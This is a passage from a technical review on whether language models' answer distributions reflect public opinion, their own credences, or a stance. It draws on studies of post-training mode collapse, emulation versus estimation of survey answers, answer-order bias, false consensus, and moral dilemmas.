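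| β | 55% of raters prefer "acceptable" | Raters split evenly | 55% of raters prefer "not acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

When β is 1, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. The result blends how often people write an answer with how often raters prefer it, so it estimates neither group's opinions. When β is small, a slight majority among the raters is enough to give their preferred answer almost all the probability.

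GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe both patterns in general terms. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, while replies with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio however small β is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the average reward, and the penalty only opposes that pressure. Both papers propose changing the rewards so that several good answers keep substantial probability. A spread that developers produced this way would be a design choice and would not need to match anyone's opinions or the model's confidence.

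The raters are also a particular group of people. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies recruited them only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia. In two of those studies, raters agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A single reward function averages over this disagreement, and training can then turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

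### Whether training produces beliefs

The credence reading requires a model to have beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that pretraining on ordinary text does not produce any. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but not every such state is a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, which isn't so for imagining. A person can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but falsely believing it would be a mistake even if it made them more confident in the kitchen.

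On their account, a base model's internal states are held to a different standard of correctness, namely how well they help predict the training text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, a base model that used it would be working as it should. True representations will often help with prediction, but they matter only as a means to it. A dictionary also contains true information without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues likewise argue that because internet text contradicts itself, there is no reason to require a model of that text to be consistent.

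Training for truthfulness could change this. If raters reward true replies, the model's internal states come to serve truth as well as prediction, and they may then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or pretraining it on text that developers chose because it was true, could have a similar effect. Text that happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns what the states are for. They also note that raters can only reward what they think is true, so the training may connect the model to the raters' beliefs instead of to the facts. They leave this question open, adding that philosophers have similar worries about whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears.

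The doubt is more serious for moral questions. A rater can look up the capital of France, but a rater scoring an answer about eating meat has to rely on a personal moral view or the developer's guidelines, because observation would not settle the question. Training might therefore reward approved moral answers rather than true ones. The argument also depends on what counts as a belief. Philosophers who attribute beliefs according to how well they predict behaviour would consider the original function of a model's internal states irrelevant.

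Even if the argument succeeds, it poses a problem for reading token probabilities as credences. Rewarding true answers may give a model credences, but it also separates token probabilities from them, because a model earns the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be true.

### Distances before and after post-training

If pretraining matches text and post-training concentrates probability, base models should be closer to survey results than post-trained models. In OpinionQA, the post-trained models' answers were further from the American public's than the base models' answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues tested this on more models in 2024, using questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-question personality test. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances from human answers, averaged over five prompts, before and after post-training.

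| Model | Japan | United States | Germany | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The distance grew in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two they tested were a matching pair, so they advise caution about the GPT-3 results.

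The base models' answers were not very close to people's answers either. The distance between the American and Japanese answers was 0.26, so every base model in the table was further from each country than the two countries were from each other. Gemma's base model was slightly closer to Japan than to the United States. These results count against the idea that a base model's default distribution estimates the opinions of any one of these countries.

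*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, repeated the comparison with newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on seven datasets. The post-trained model was further from the target distribution than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. For Gemma on GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance) rose from 0.094 to 0.270 after post-training. However, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and renormalising discarded the rest.

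The same paper found that the change is reversible. The researchers trained models on many people's answers to the same questions, along with other varied data, and tested them on datasets from other sources. The average divergence was 0.069 whether they started from base models or post-trained ones, compared with 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for ordinary post-trained models without this training. Ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed what a model needs to match human answers.

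Post-training can also improve predictions of people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, using prompts that described the group to be predicted. On its scale, 0 is the score for spreading probability evenly and 100 is a perfect prediction. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, and lowered them where people were most divided. Across questions sorted by how much people disagreed, the correlation between disagreement and improvement was −0.94. The paper splits the average effect into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from reduced entropy. However, it used token probabilities for the base models and stated distributions for the post-trained ones, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and method.

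In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined which stage of post-training narrows the answers of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. "Preference pairs" means training directly on better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

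| Version | Example replies | Preference pairs | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Rewards caused little of the damage here, even though the Think version's reward stage had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is consistent with the formula, because many of the rewards were for things like correct mathematics and working code, and a reward that is the same for two opinions should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

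Most of the loss of diversity in the Think version came from training on example replies written by two other language models. The model was still learning frequencies at that stage, but they were the frequencies of those two models' replies. The diversity of its own replies fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. These figures measure differences in the meaning of whole replies, and some of the model's replies on PRISM still contradicted one another, so the figures don't translate directly into shares of opinion.

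### Emulating people and estimating their answers

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that earlier studies often conflated. In emulation, a model answers as one participant many times, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. The paper compares both with Americans' answers to 59 four-option questions on economic issues from a September 2019 Pew survey.

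The researchers tested three pairs of base and post-trained models under seven conditions. One condition named no demographic group, and the other six each named one: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants or people with upper incomes. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text replies per question without seeing the options. The base models continued an interview transcript, in which an earlier answer such as "I am a Democrat" established the group. The researchers instructed the post-trained models to simulate a participant and raised their temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Another language model then matched the replies to the survey's options. Its matches agreed with a human annotator's in 74% of the cases checked.

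The table gives the average errors over the seven conditions, where lower is better. The Wasserstein distances run from 0 to 3 because the researchers did not rescale them.

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B), base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 (14B), post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
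| Olmo 3 (7B), base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 (7B), post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 (32B), base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 (32B), post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation in every condition. The post-trained models were generally better at estimation, although the two 7B models were about equal. This fits an earlier finding by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) that models describe opinion distributions more accurately than they reproduce them by sampling.

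Despite their advantage at emulation, the base models beat an even spread on total variation distance in only 11 of 21 comparisons. All three models beat it for Democrats and very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people. This is partly because those first two groups gave more lopsided answers, which made the even spread easier to beat. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the even spread in 20 of the 21 comparisons, so even when they missed the exact shares, they usually put probability on nearby options.

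For each of the 15 pairs of groups, the researchers also compared the distance between the two groups' real answers with the distance between the model's versions of those answers. In the base models, pairs that were further apart in reality tended to be further apart in the model's versions too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.75, but the distances were about 70% of their true size. In the post-trained models, the correlations were weaker, between 0.35 and 0.59, and the distances were about twice their true size.

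These results are strong evidence against treating a post-trained model's sampled answers as its estimate of public opinion. When no group was named, the emulation instruction was to give replies that "reflect the full range of American opinion". The 32B Olmo model's sampled answers were still 0.429 away from the public's, but its stated estimate was only 0.170 away, so it could have produced a much more accurate distribution than the one it sampled from.

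The base-model results should be treated with caution because the two kinds of model received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap in emulation. The survey is also older than much of the models' training text and covers only economic questions, and the findings may not apply to larger models. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test the base versions of leading commercial models because companies do not release them.

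### A character, lost entropy or a stance

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest an explanation based on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model continuing an interview can simulate any of these characters. When a post-trained model is asked to answer as a Democrat, the Assistant plays a Democrat, which could produce repetitive answers and exaggerate differences between groups. The Assistant would still be good at estimating public opinion, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions about the public from what it knows.

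A simpler explanation is that post-training reduces entropy, with no character involved. Lost entropy could also produce the exaggerated group differences that seem to favour the character explanation. If a base model gives an option a probability of 0.60 for Democrats and 0.40 for Republicans, lowering the temperature to 0.3 changes these to 0.79 and 0.21. The gap nearly triples, from 0.20 to 0.58, which is about the ratio between the post-trained models' twofold exaggeration and the base models' 70%.

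One could distinguish the two explanations by sharpening each base model's answer distribution until its entropy equals that of its post-trained partner. If lost entropy is the whole explanation, the two distributions should then nearly match and have the same most common answers. If the most common answers differ, post-training has done more than reduce entropy. Giving both models the same interview transcript would also remove the difference in prompts.

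Evidence from inside the models could help too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the Assistant character to a direction in a model's internal activity, and some prompts and conversations move the model away from the Assistant end. If the character limits the model's emulation of people, this movement should make its emulated answers more varied and bring the differences between groups closer to their true size. Raising the temperature alone should not have the same effect on the group differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues also propose checking whether prompts about different groups pass through shared internal representations.

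The third possibility is that the model has a stance of its own. *Emulate or Estimate?* is weak evidence about this because it never asked the models for their own opinions. If a stance affected the role-play, it should pull every group's answers in the same direction and make the groups more alike, but the post-trained models made them more different. The errors for individual groups are harder to interpret because they measure how far the model's answers were from the real ones, but not in which direction. The post-trained Qwen3 model's answers were 0.597 from those of very conservative people and 0.400 from those of very liberal people. If its conservative answers were too liberal, its own stance might be affecting them, and if they were too conservative, it was producing a caricature.

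The stance and character explanations can both be true. An author can write a narrator who is certain that eating meat is wrong without sharing that view. Similarly, an Assistant character could have opinions that the network does not express when it plays someone else. One could test for a stance by asking the model what it thinks and comparing how moral arguments and polls change its answer, as suggested earlier. Repeating this test at different points along the Assistant axis would show whether the opinion belongs to the Assistant character or appears whichever character the model plays.

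## How the result changes with the way the distribution is obtained

To test a model for a stance, researchers have to turn its replies into numbers, and different methods often give different numbers for the same model and question. In tests on 2024 models, the distance between GPT-4's answer distributions and survey results more than doubled when researchers switched methods. The results should have differed only by small errors if GPT-4 had one credence or one population estimate and every method measured it.

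### Three methods and a coin

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three methods of obtaining a model's answer distribution. The first reads the token probabilities of the option letters, as OpinionQA does. In the second, the model writes a string of 30 answers, such as "ABBBAABD…", and the researchers count how often each letter appears. In the third, the model writes a percentage for each option.

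The first test of the methods used a biased coin. The prompt contained the coin's probability of landing heads and an instruction to simulate a flip. If that probability is 0.7, the token "H" should also have a probability of 0.7, but the token probabilities were often far from the stated bias. When the model wrote a string of 30 flips or gave a percentage, the results were much closer. The errors can't be due to the model lacking the right distribution, because the prompt contained it. The task was also to simulate a flip, not to guess the more likely outcome, for which always answering "H" would be correct with a 0.7 bias.

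The survey questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new poll about how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also contained the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's answers.

| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | String of 30 answers | Stated distribution |
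|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The unadjusted token probabilities did worse than an even spread over the options, which scores 0.363. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, which suggests that its token probabilities contained information about opinion but were too concentrated on one or two options. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3.

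Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and producing it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They define it as the percentage by which the error of the strings exceeds the error of the stated distributions:

gap = (error of the strings / error of the stated distributions) − 1

GPT-4's error is about 21% higher when it writes a string of 30 answers (0.278 against 0.229), and Claude 3 Opus's is about 44% higher. Some of the gap comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 random draws from the real survey answers would miss the true shares by 0.115 on average. However, a string is easier to get right than 30 separate conversations, because each answer can depend on the earlier ones, which lets the model even out the proportions.

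Every prompt asked about a named group, so all three methods were ways of estimating that group's answers. The stated distribution is the best candidate for such an estimate, because it was the most accurate and is the only one of the three in which the model states the group's shares in its reply. It was still rough. On the OpinionQA and book questions, GPT-4's stated distributions were 0.204 from the real answers, compared with 0.250 for people who tried the same task.

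None of the three is a credence, because no model was asked which answer was right. A stated distribution can express credences when a model is asked for them. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. For one patient it gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. These numbers express the model's confidence about what the patient has, not a prediction of how many doctors would choose each diagnosis.

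Researchers usually read token probabilities at the first token of the reply, but a chat model may begin with "Sure!" or "I don't have personal opinions" and pick an option later or not at all. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of post-trained models do not match the answers the models write.

### What newer models do

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 conversations. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. When they reversed the proportions, it always answered B, so it was using the instruction only to pick the likelier option.

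Raising the temperature can't fix this, because for some of the target distributions the scores of the top two options differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 makes the first option about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Reasoning through a sampling procedure didn't help much either, because the procedure needs a random number and the model's numbers weren't random. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of conversations. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of conversations.

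Jang and colleagues then tried both approaches on 100 OpinionQA questions. When GPT-4o answered as each of 100 simulated respondents, the combined answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the survey results. A single stated distribution per question was only 0.22 away. They also found that base models were better samplers than their post-trained versions in all three model families they compared, which agrees with the results on emulation in *Emulate or Estimate?*

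One experiment tested whether post-training itself was responsible by adding different fractions of its weight changes to the base model Qwen2.5. The average distance from the target distributions was 0.198 with none of the changes, 0.459 with all of them, and 0.519 with 125% of them. Another version of Qwen2.5, with much more pretraining on code but no training on instructions, sampled about as well as the base model.

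A model can learn to sample better without learning anything about the distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a small post-trained Qwen2.5 model on a coin with a stated 0.005 probability of landing heads, and it gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. They then trained it on groups of replies to the same prompt, giving each reply the reward

2 × (target probability of its answer − share of the other replies with that answer)

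Suppose the target is 70% heads and all the other replies in the group are "heads". Another "heads" gets a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6, while "tails" gets 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6, so the model is rewarded for giving whichever answer is too rare. After training, the probability of heads for the same coin was 0.041. Sampling also improved for kinds of distribution not used in training. Larger models without the training were no better than the small one.

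Like the emulation results, this is evidence against reading a post-trained model's answer frequencies as its estimate of the population's answers, since the training changed only whether the model's answers followed numbers it already had. A good match after such training wouldn't reveal the model's own credence either, because the model would match whatever distribution the prompt specified.

Recent models still simulate respondents inaccurately. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer eight policy questions as each of 640 personas. On average, the share of personas choosing a given option differed from the real population's share by 31 percentage points for GPT-6-sol and 30 points for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The temperature was 0, so a model's answers to a question could vary only with the persona.

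### The order and labels of the options

Which answer is listed first should have little effect on the share of people who choose each answer in a survey, and no effect on a credence. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, using 43 models and 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They compared the models' token probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

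The census answers vary a lot in how evenly they are spread. People divide almost equally on the question about their sex, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A base model's answers to these two questions had about the same entropy. This suggested that the models were responding to something other than the content, so the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the letter A:

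A-bias = probability of choosing the option labelled A − 1 / number of options

They averaged this over different orders of the answers, keeping the labels in alphabetical order. An unbiased model would score 0, but every model had a substantial A-bias, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

Averaging over the orders also removes the effect of the bias from the answer distribution. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 whatever it stands for. It seems to be 90% in favour of eating meat when "acceptable" comes first and 10% in favour when it comes second, so the average is 0.50/0.50. Because the model's probabilities don't depend on the question, this average represents neither a divided public nor uncertainty in the model about the ethics of eating meat.

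After this correction, base models of every size gave answers spread almost perfectly evenly across the options on every question. Post-trained models' answers were less evenly spread but not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

These results are evidence that a tendency towards even answers explains much of the apparent match between models and human groups, which OpinionQA's scores alone could not show. A model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will seem to represent whichever groups are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Models had seemed to represent people aged 65 and over and widowed people poorly, and these were the age and marital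 groups with the least even answers. The finding that post-training moves models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans may also be partly an artefact of answer order.

The census questions are a harsh test of the population reading, because a model has no sex or income to report and wasn't prompted to predict anyone else's. This objection is weaker for the opinion-survey results, but those cover only token probabilities from models that are now old, not stated distributions.

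Order still matters in newer models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that reordering a list changed which items Gemini and Qwen3 models favoured when asked to choose at random. By contrast, shuffling the options for GPT-6-sol's simulated respondents changed their average error only from 31 to 33 points. Jang and colleagues deliberately varied the wording and the order of the options between simulated respondents, which cut the error of the combined answers by 21%. The added variety makes the totals look more like a population's, but it comes partly from the layout of the prompt rather than from the respondents.

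The order of whole questions can also matter. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They asked it to predict the answer of a randomly chosen respondent to a particular survey, so the probabilities should equal population shares. Its errors on six questions ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. For example, Jev's estimate of the share of people with a retirement account was 69.7%, but the actual share was 56.4%.

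Wu and Xiao also used Jev to predict combinations of answers. If 40% of people have credit-card debt and half of those have a car loan, 20% have both. Starting with people who have car loans and asking how many of them have credit-card debt must also give 20%. In both cases they tested, reversing the order changed the predicted combinations, so the two sets of predictions can't both come from a single estimate of one population. If the total variation distance between them is D, at least one must be at least D/2 from the truth.

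### When sampling does better

Stated distributions do not always match human opinion best. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether short texts, 101 from each of three datasets, were offensive, abusive or hate speech. They then compared its answers with human annotators' answers. For the sampling method, they asked for a yes or no ten times per text. The table gives the average total variation distance from the annotators' votes.

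| Dataset | Stated distribution | Sampling, temperature 2 | Sampling, temperature 0.8 | Sampling, temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Texts from several domains | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Token probabilities did about as well as sampling. The most likely reason these results differ from those of Meister and colleagues is the data. All the annotators agreed on 69% of the items in the first dataset, 86% in the second and 42% in the third, and Pavlovic and Poesio found that sampling's advantage came mainly from these items. A model that gives the annotators' answer all ten times matches a unanimous vote exactly, while a stated distribution that hedges does not. On OpinionQA's contested questions, giving the same answer every time lowers a model's score. Each text also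 had only two to eight annotators, so the vote shares are crude estimates of what a larger group would say.

A temperature of 2 helped most on the dataset with the most disagreement, but 0.8 was better on the chatbot conversations, so the results don't show that 2 is the right temperature for measuring opinions in general. If researchers choose the temperature that best fits human answers, the resulting distribution partly reflects those answers, so its fit isn't independent evidence that the model was estimating them.

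Pavlovic and Poesio interpret the distributions as opinions but note that others commonly read them as the model's uncertainty. They therefore also calculated expected calibration errors, which fell slightly as the temperature rose. But the errors were all between 0.92 and 0.99, which would mean that the model was confident and almost always wrong. This is hard to reconcile with how closely the model matched the annotators, so the errors are poor evidence about its uncertainty.

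### One statement, two questions

A more direct test is to ask the same model for its own view and for its prediction of other people's views. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) did this with 35 models and 4,407 statements in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. For each statement, they asked whether the model agreed and whether most other people would agree, and recorded the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". They also asked 2,046 people the same two questions, with each person rating 50 statements.

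The models' two answers differed for about 10% of the statements, most often for aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. The low rate doesn't necessarily support the population reading, because many of the statements were simple facts, such as that plants can't survive without light. For those statements, a model with its own views and an accurate picture of the public would give the same answer to both questions.

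The probabilities are more revealing than the yes-or-no answers. GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether it agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, but only 0.40 when asked whether most people agree. If 0.95 were its estimate of the share of people who agree, it should have been almost certain that most people do. So at least one of the two probabilities is not a good guide to its estimate of how many people agree. Of the human respondents, 86% agreed with the statement and 95% thought that most others would.

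Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probabilities as the answers of a simulated population, and scored every statement on how widely the population's members agreed on it and knew that they agreed. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical support for assuming that a model's confidence in an answer reflects how often people give it.

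*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports the closest test on a moral question. Six models were given prompts that described someone who witnesses a crime and asked one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The 1,296 prompts also varied the seriousness of the crime and the witness's relationship to the offender, from stranger to family member.

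On average, the models answered that reporting was right in over 90% of cases and that they would report in over 90%, but they predicted that people would report in only about half. Their own decisions matched their moral judgements rather than their predictions of human behaviour. In one case, where a best friend was burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini judged that reporting would be right but predicted, citing loyalty, that people would not do it.

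This is good evidence that a model's answer in its own voice need not be a prediction of what people do. It is weaker evidence that the answer need not be a prediction of what people think, because people may think they should report a friend and still not do it. A model that took its moral judgements entirely from majority opinion could produce the same results. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a fourth question about what share of people think reporting is right.

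An answer distribution can also mix the model's own credences with its predictions of human opinion. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that when models give an example value for some quantity, their samples shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. If moral answers work the same way, one distribution could be part prediction and part evaluation, and readers could not tell from the numbers how much of each it contains.

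### Whether a stance affects the estimate

People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. If models had the same tendency, even their explicit estimates of a population's opinions would partly reflect their own views. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four models with stories from a 1977 experiment on people. In one story, students vote on whether to write term papers individually or in groups.

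In the original experiment, people chose an option and then estimated how many others would choose it. The models' free choices were too one-sided to repeat this (GPT-4 played 40 student characters and voted for individual papers every time), so the researchers assigned the model a choice before asking for its estimate. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate of support for the first option was when it was assigned that option rather than the other.

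| Story and first option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 (70B) | Mixtral 8x7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: individual | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket: sign a form | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space research: vote for | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

The effect was usually smaller than in people, but it varied widely between stories and changed with other text in the prompt. In the supermarket story, an argument against the assigned choice reversed the effect for Claude 3 Opus, from 25.5 to −29.5, and an unrelated argument raised it from 1.0 to 37.0 for Llama 2. These shifts suggest that the models were reacting to whatever the prompt contained. Because the choices were assigned, the results can't show that a model's own convictions distort its estimates.

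A false consensus effect need not be irrational. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that one's own opinion is a sample of one from the population. Suppose someone who knows nothing about public opinion considers every possible share equally likely. If they themselves accept eating meat, their best estimate of the share who accept it is 2/3, and if they don't, it is 1/3. After learning the opinions of n other randomly chosen people, the difference that their own opinion makes shrinks to

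1 / (n + 3)

With 100 other opinions available, one's own answer should shift an estimate of public opinion by about one percentage point. For a model trained on the writing of millions of people, the shift should be very small, so differences of 20 or 40 points look like errors.

Models' estimates of public opinion sometimes lean in the direction one would expect from their politics. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found a liberal lean in OpenAI's post-trained models. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, many models predicted that 60% to 80% or more of Americans had a favourable view of Kamala Harris during the 2024 election, when polls were close to evenly split. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and changed direction depending on the poll. The researchers think skewed training text explains the errors better than the models' own preferences, but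 they didn't ask the models for their preferences, so the results can't rule out either explanation.

### An experiment to separate them

Few studies have asked a model both for its own answer to a moral question and for the share of people who would give that answer, then compared both with a survey. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them, already has respondents give their own answer and predict the distribution of everyone else's (*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, 2024). It favours answers that are more common than respondents predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used this method to train language models and reports a case in which a model's own answers had collapsed onto one option while its predictions of others' answers had not.

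For each moral claim, an experiment would need separate prompts for the model's verdict, its credence that the claim is true, and its estimate of the share of a named population that accepts it. Researchers would put each prompt in a new conversation, vary the wording and the order of the options, and use claims on which the model and the public are likely to disagree.

The same data would show how far a model's estimates lean towards its own view. Let h be the share in the survey, s the model's estimate of it, and c the model's stated credence. One could fit

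s − h = b × (c − h)

across many questions. If b is 0, the model's view has no effect on its estimates, and if b is 1, the estimates simply repeat its credences. With a survey share of 0.80, a credence of 0.20 and an estimate of 0.74, b is 0.1.

A positive b could also arise if skewed training text pushed a model's credences and its estimates in the same direction. To test for this, researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite moral views, using arguments that contain no information about how many people hold those views. If the copies then gave different estimates of the same country's opinions, their own views would be distorting those estimates. If their credences differed but their estimates stayed the same, the model would be keeping the two separate.

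## Whether model uncertainty follows human disagreement on moral questions

If a model's answer distribution estimates how people would answer, its spread should follow the human vote on each moral question, from an even split to near-unanimity. If the distribution is instead the model's own credence, it can differ from the vote, but it should stay about the same when only the wording changes, and it should fit the model's other moral judgements. Several studies since 2023 have measured either agreement with human votes or this kind of consistency, usually without setting out to compare the two readings.

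### Disagreement, hesitation and repeated runs

A survey that asks each person once can't show why the votes are split. Half the people may be firmly on one side and half on the other, or everyone may be torn and answer almost at random. Researchers have to ask the same people again to tell which is the case.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had 82 people decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients came up twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, in varying layouts. On the most contested pair, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient, yet people gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time on average. Choosing at random would have produced about 59% over 20 answers. On another pair, the majority was 71.9%, but people were hardly more consistent (87.9%). So among contested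 questions, the size of the majority is a poor guide to how torn individuals are.

The earlier formula for splitting a variance, m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p, can separate hesitation within people from disagreement between them. Here p is one person's probability of choosing the first patient, and m is the average of p over everyone. The first term on the right measures hesitation, and the second measures disagreement. For the most contested pair, the left side is 0.25, and the published figures imply about 0.10 for hesitation and 0.15 for disagreement.

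In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder ones. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A changed answer can therefore reflect doubt, a change of mind or a lapse of attention.

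Asking one model the same question 100 times produces a third kind of variation. Because the runs all come from one network, they are more like one person answering repeatedly than 100 people with different upbringings and values. Unlike with a person, however, the sampling software introduces the randomness, and the user can increase or decrease it. Measurements are needed to determine whether this variation resembles human disagreement or human hesitation.

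### MoralChoice

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. Each scenario describes a situation and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

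To map replies to actions, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the replies that favour an action, much as in the Minimal Assent Connection:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every reply s that favours action a in scenario x

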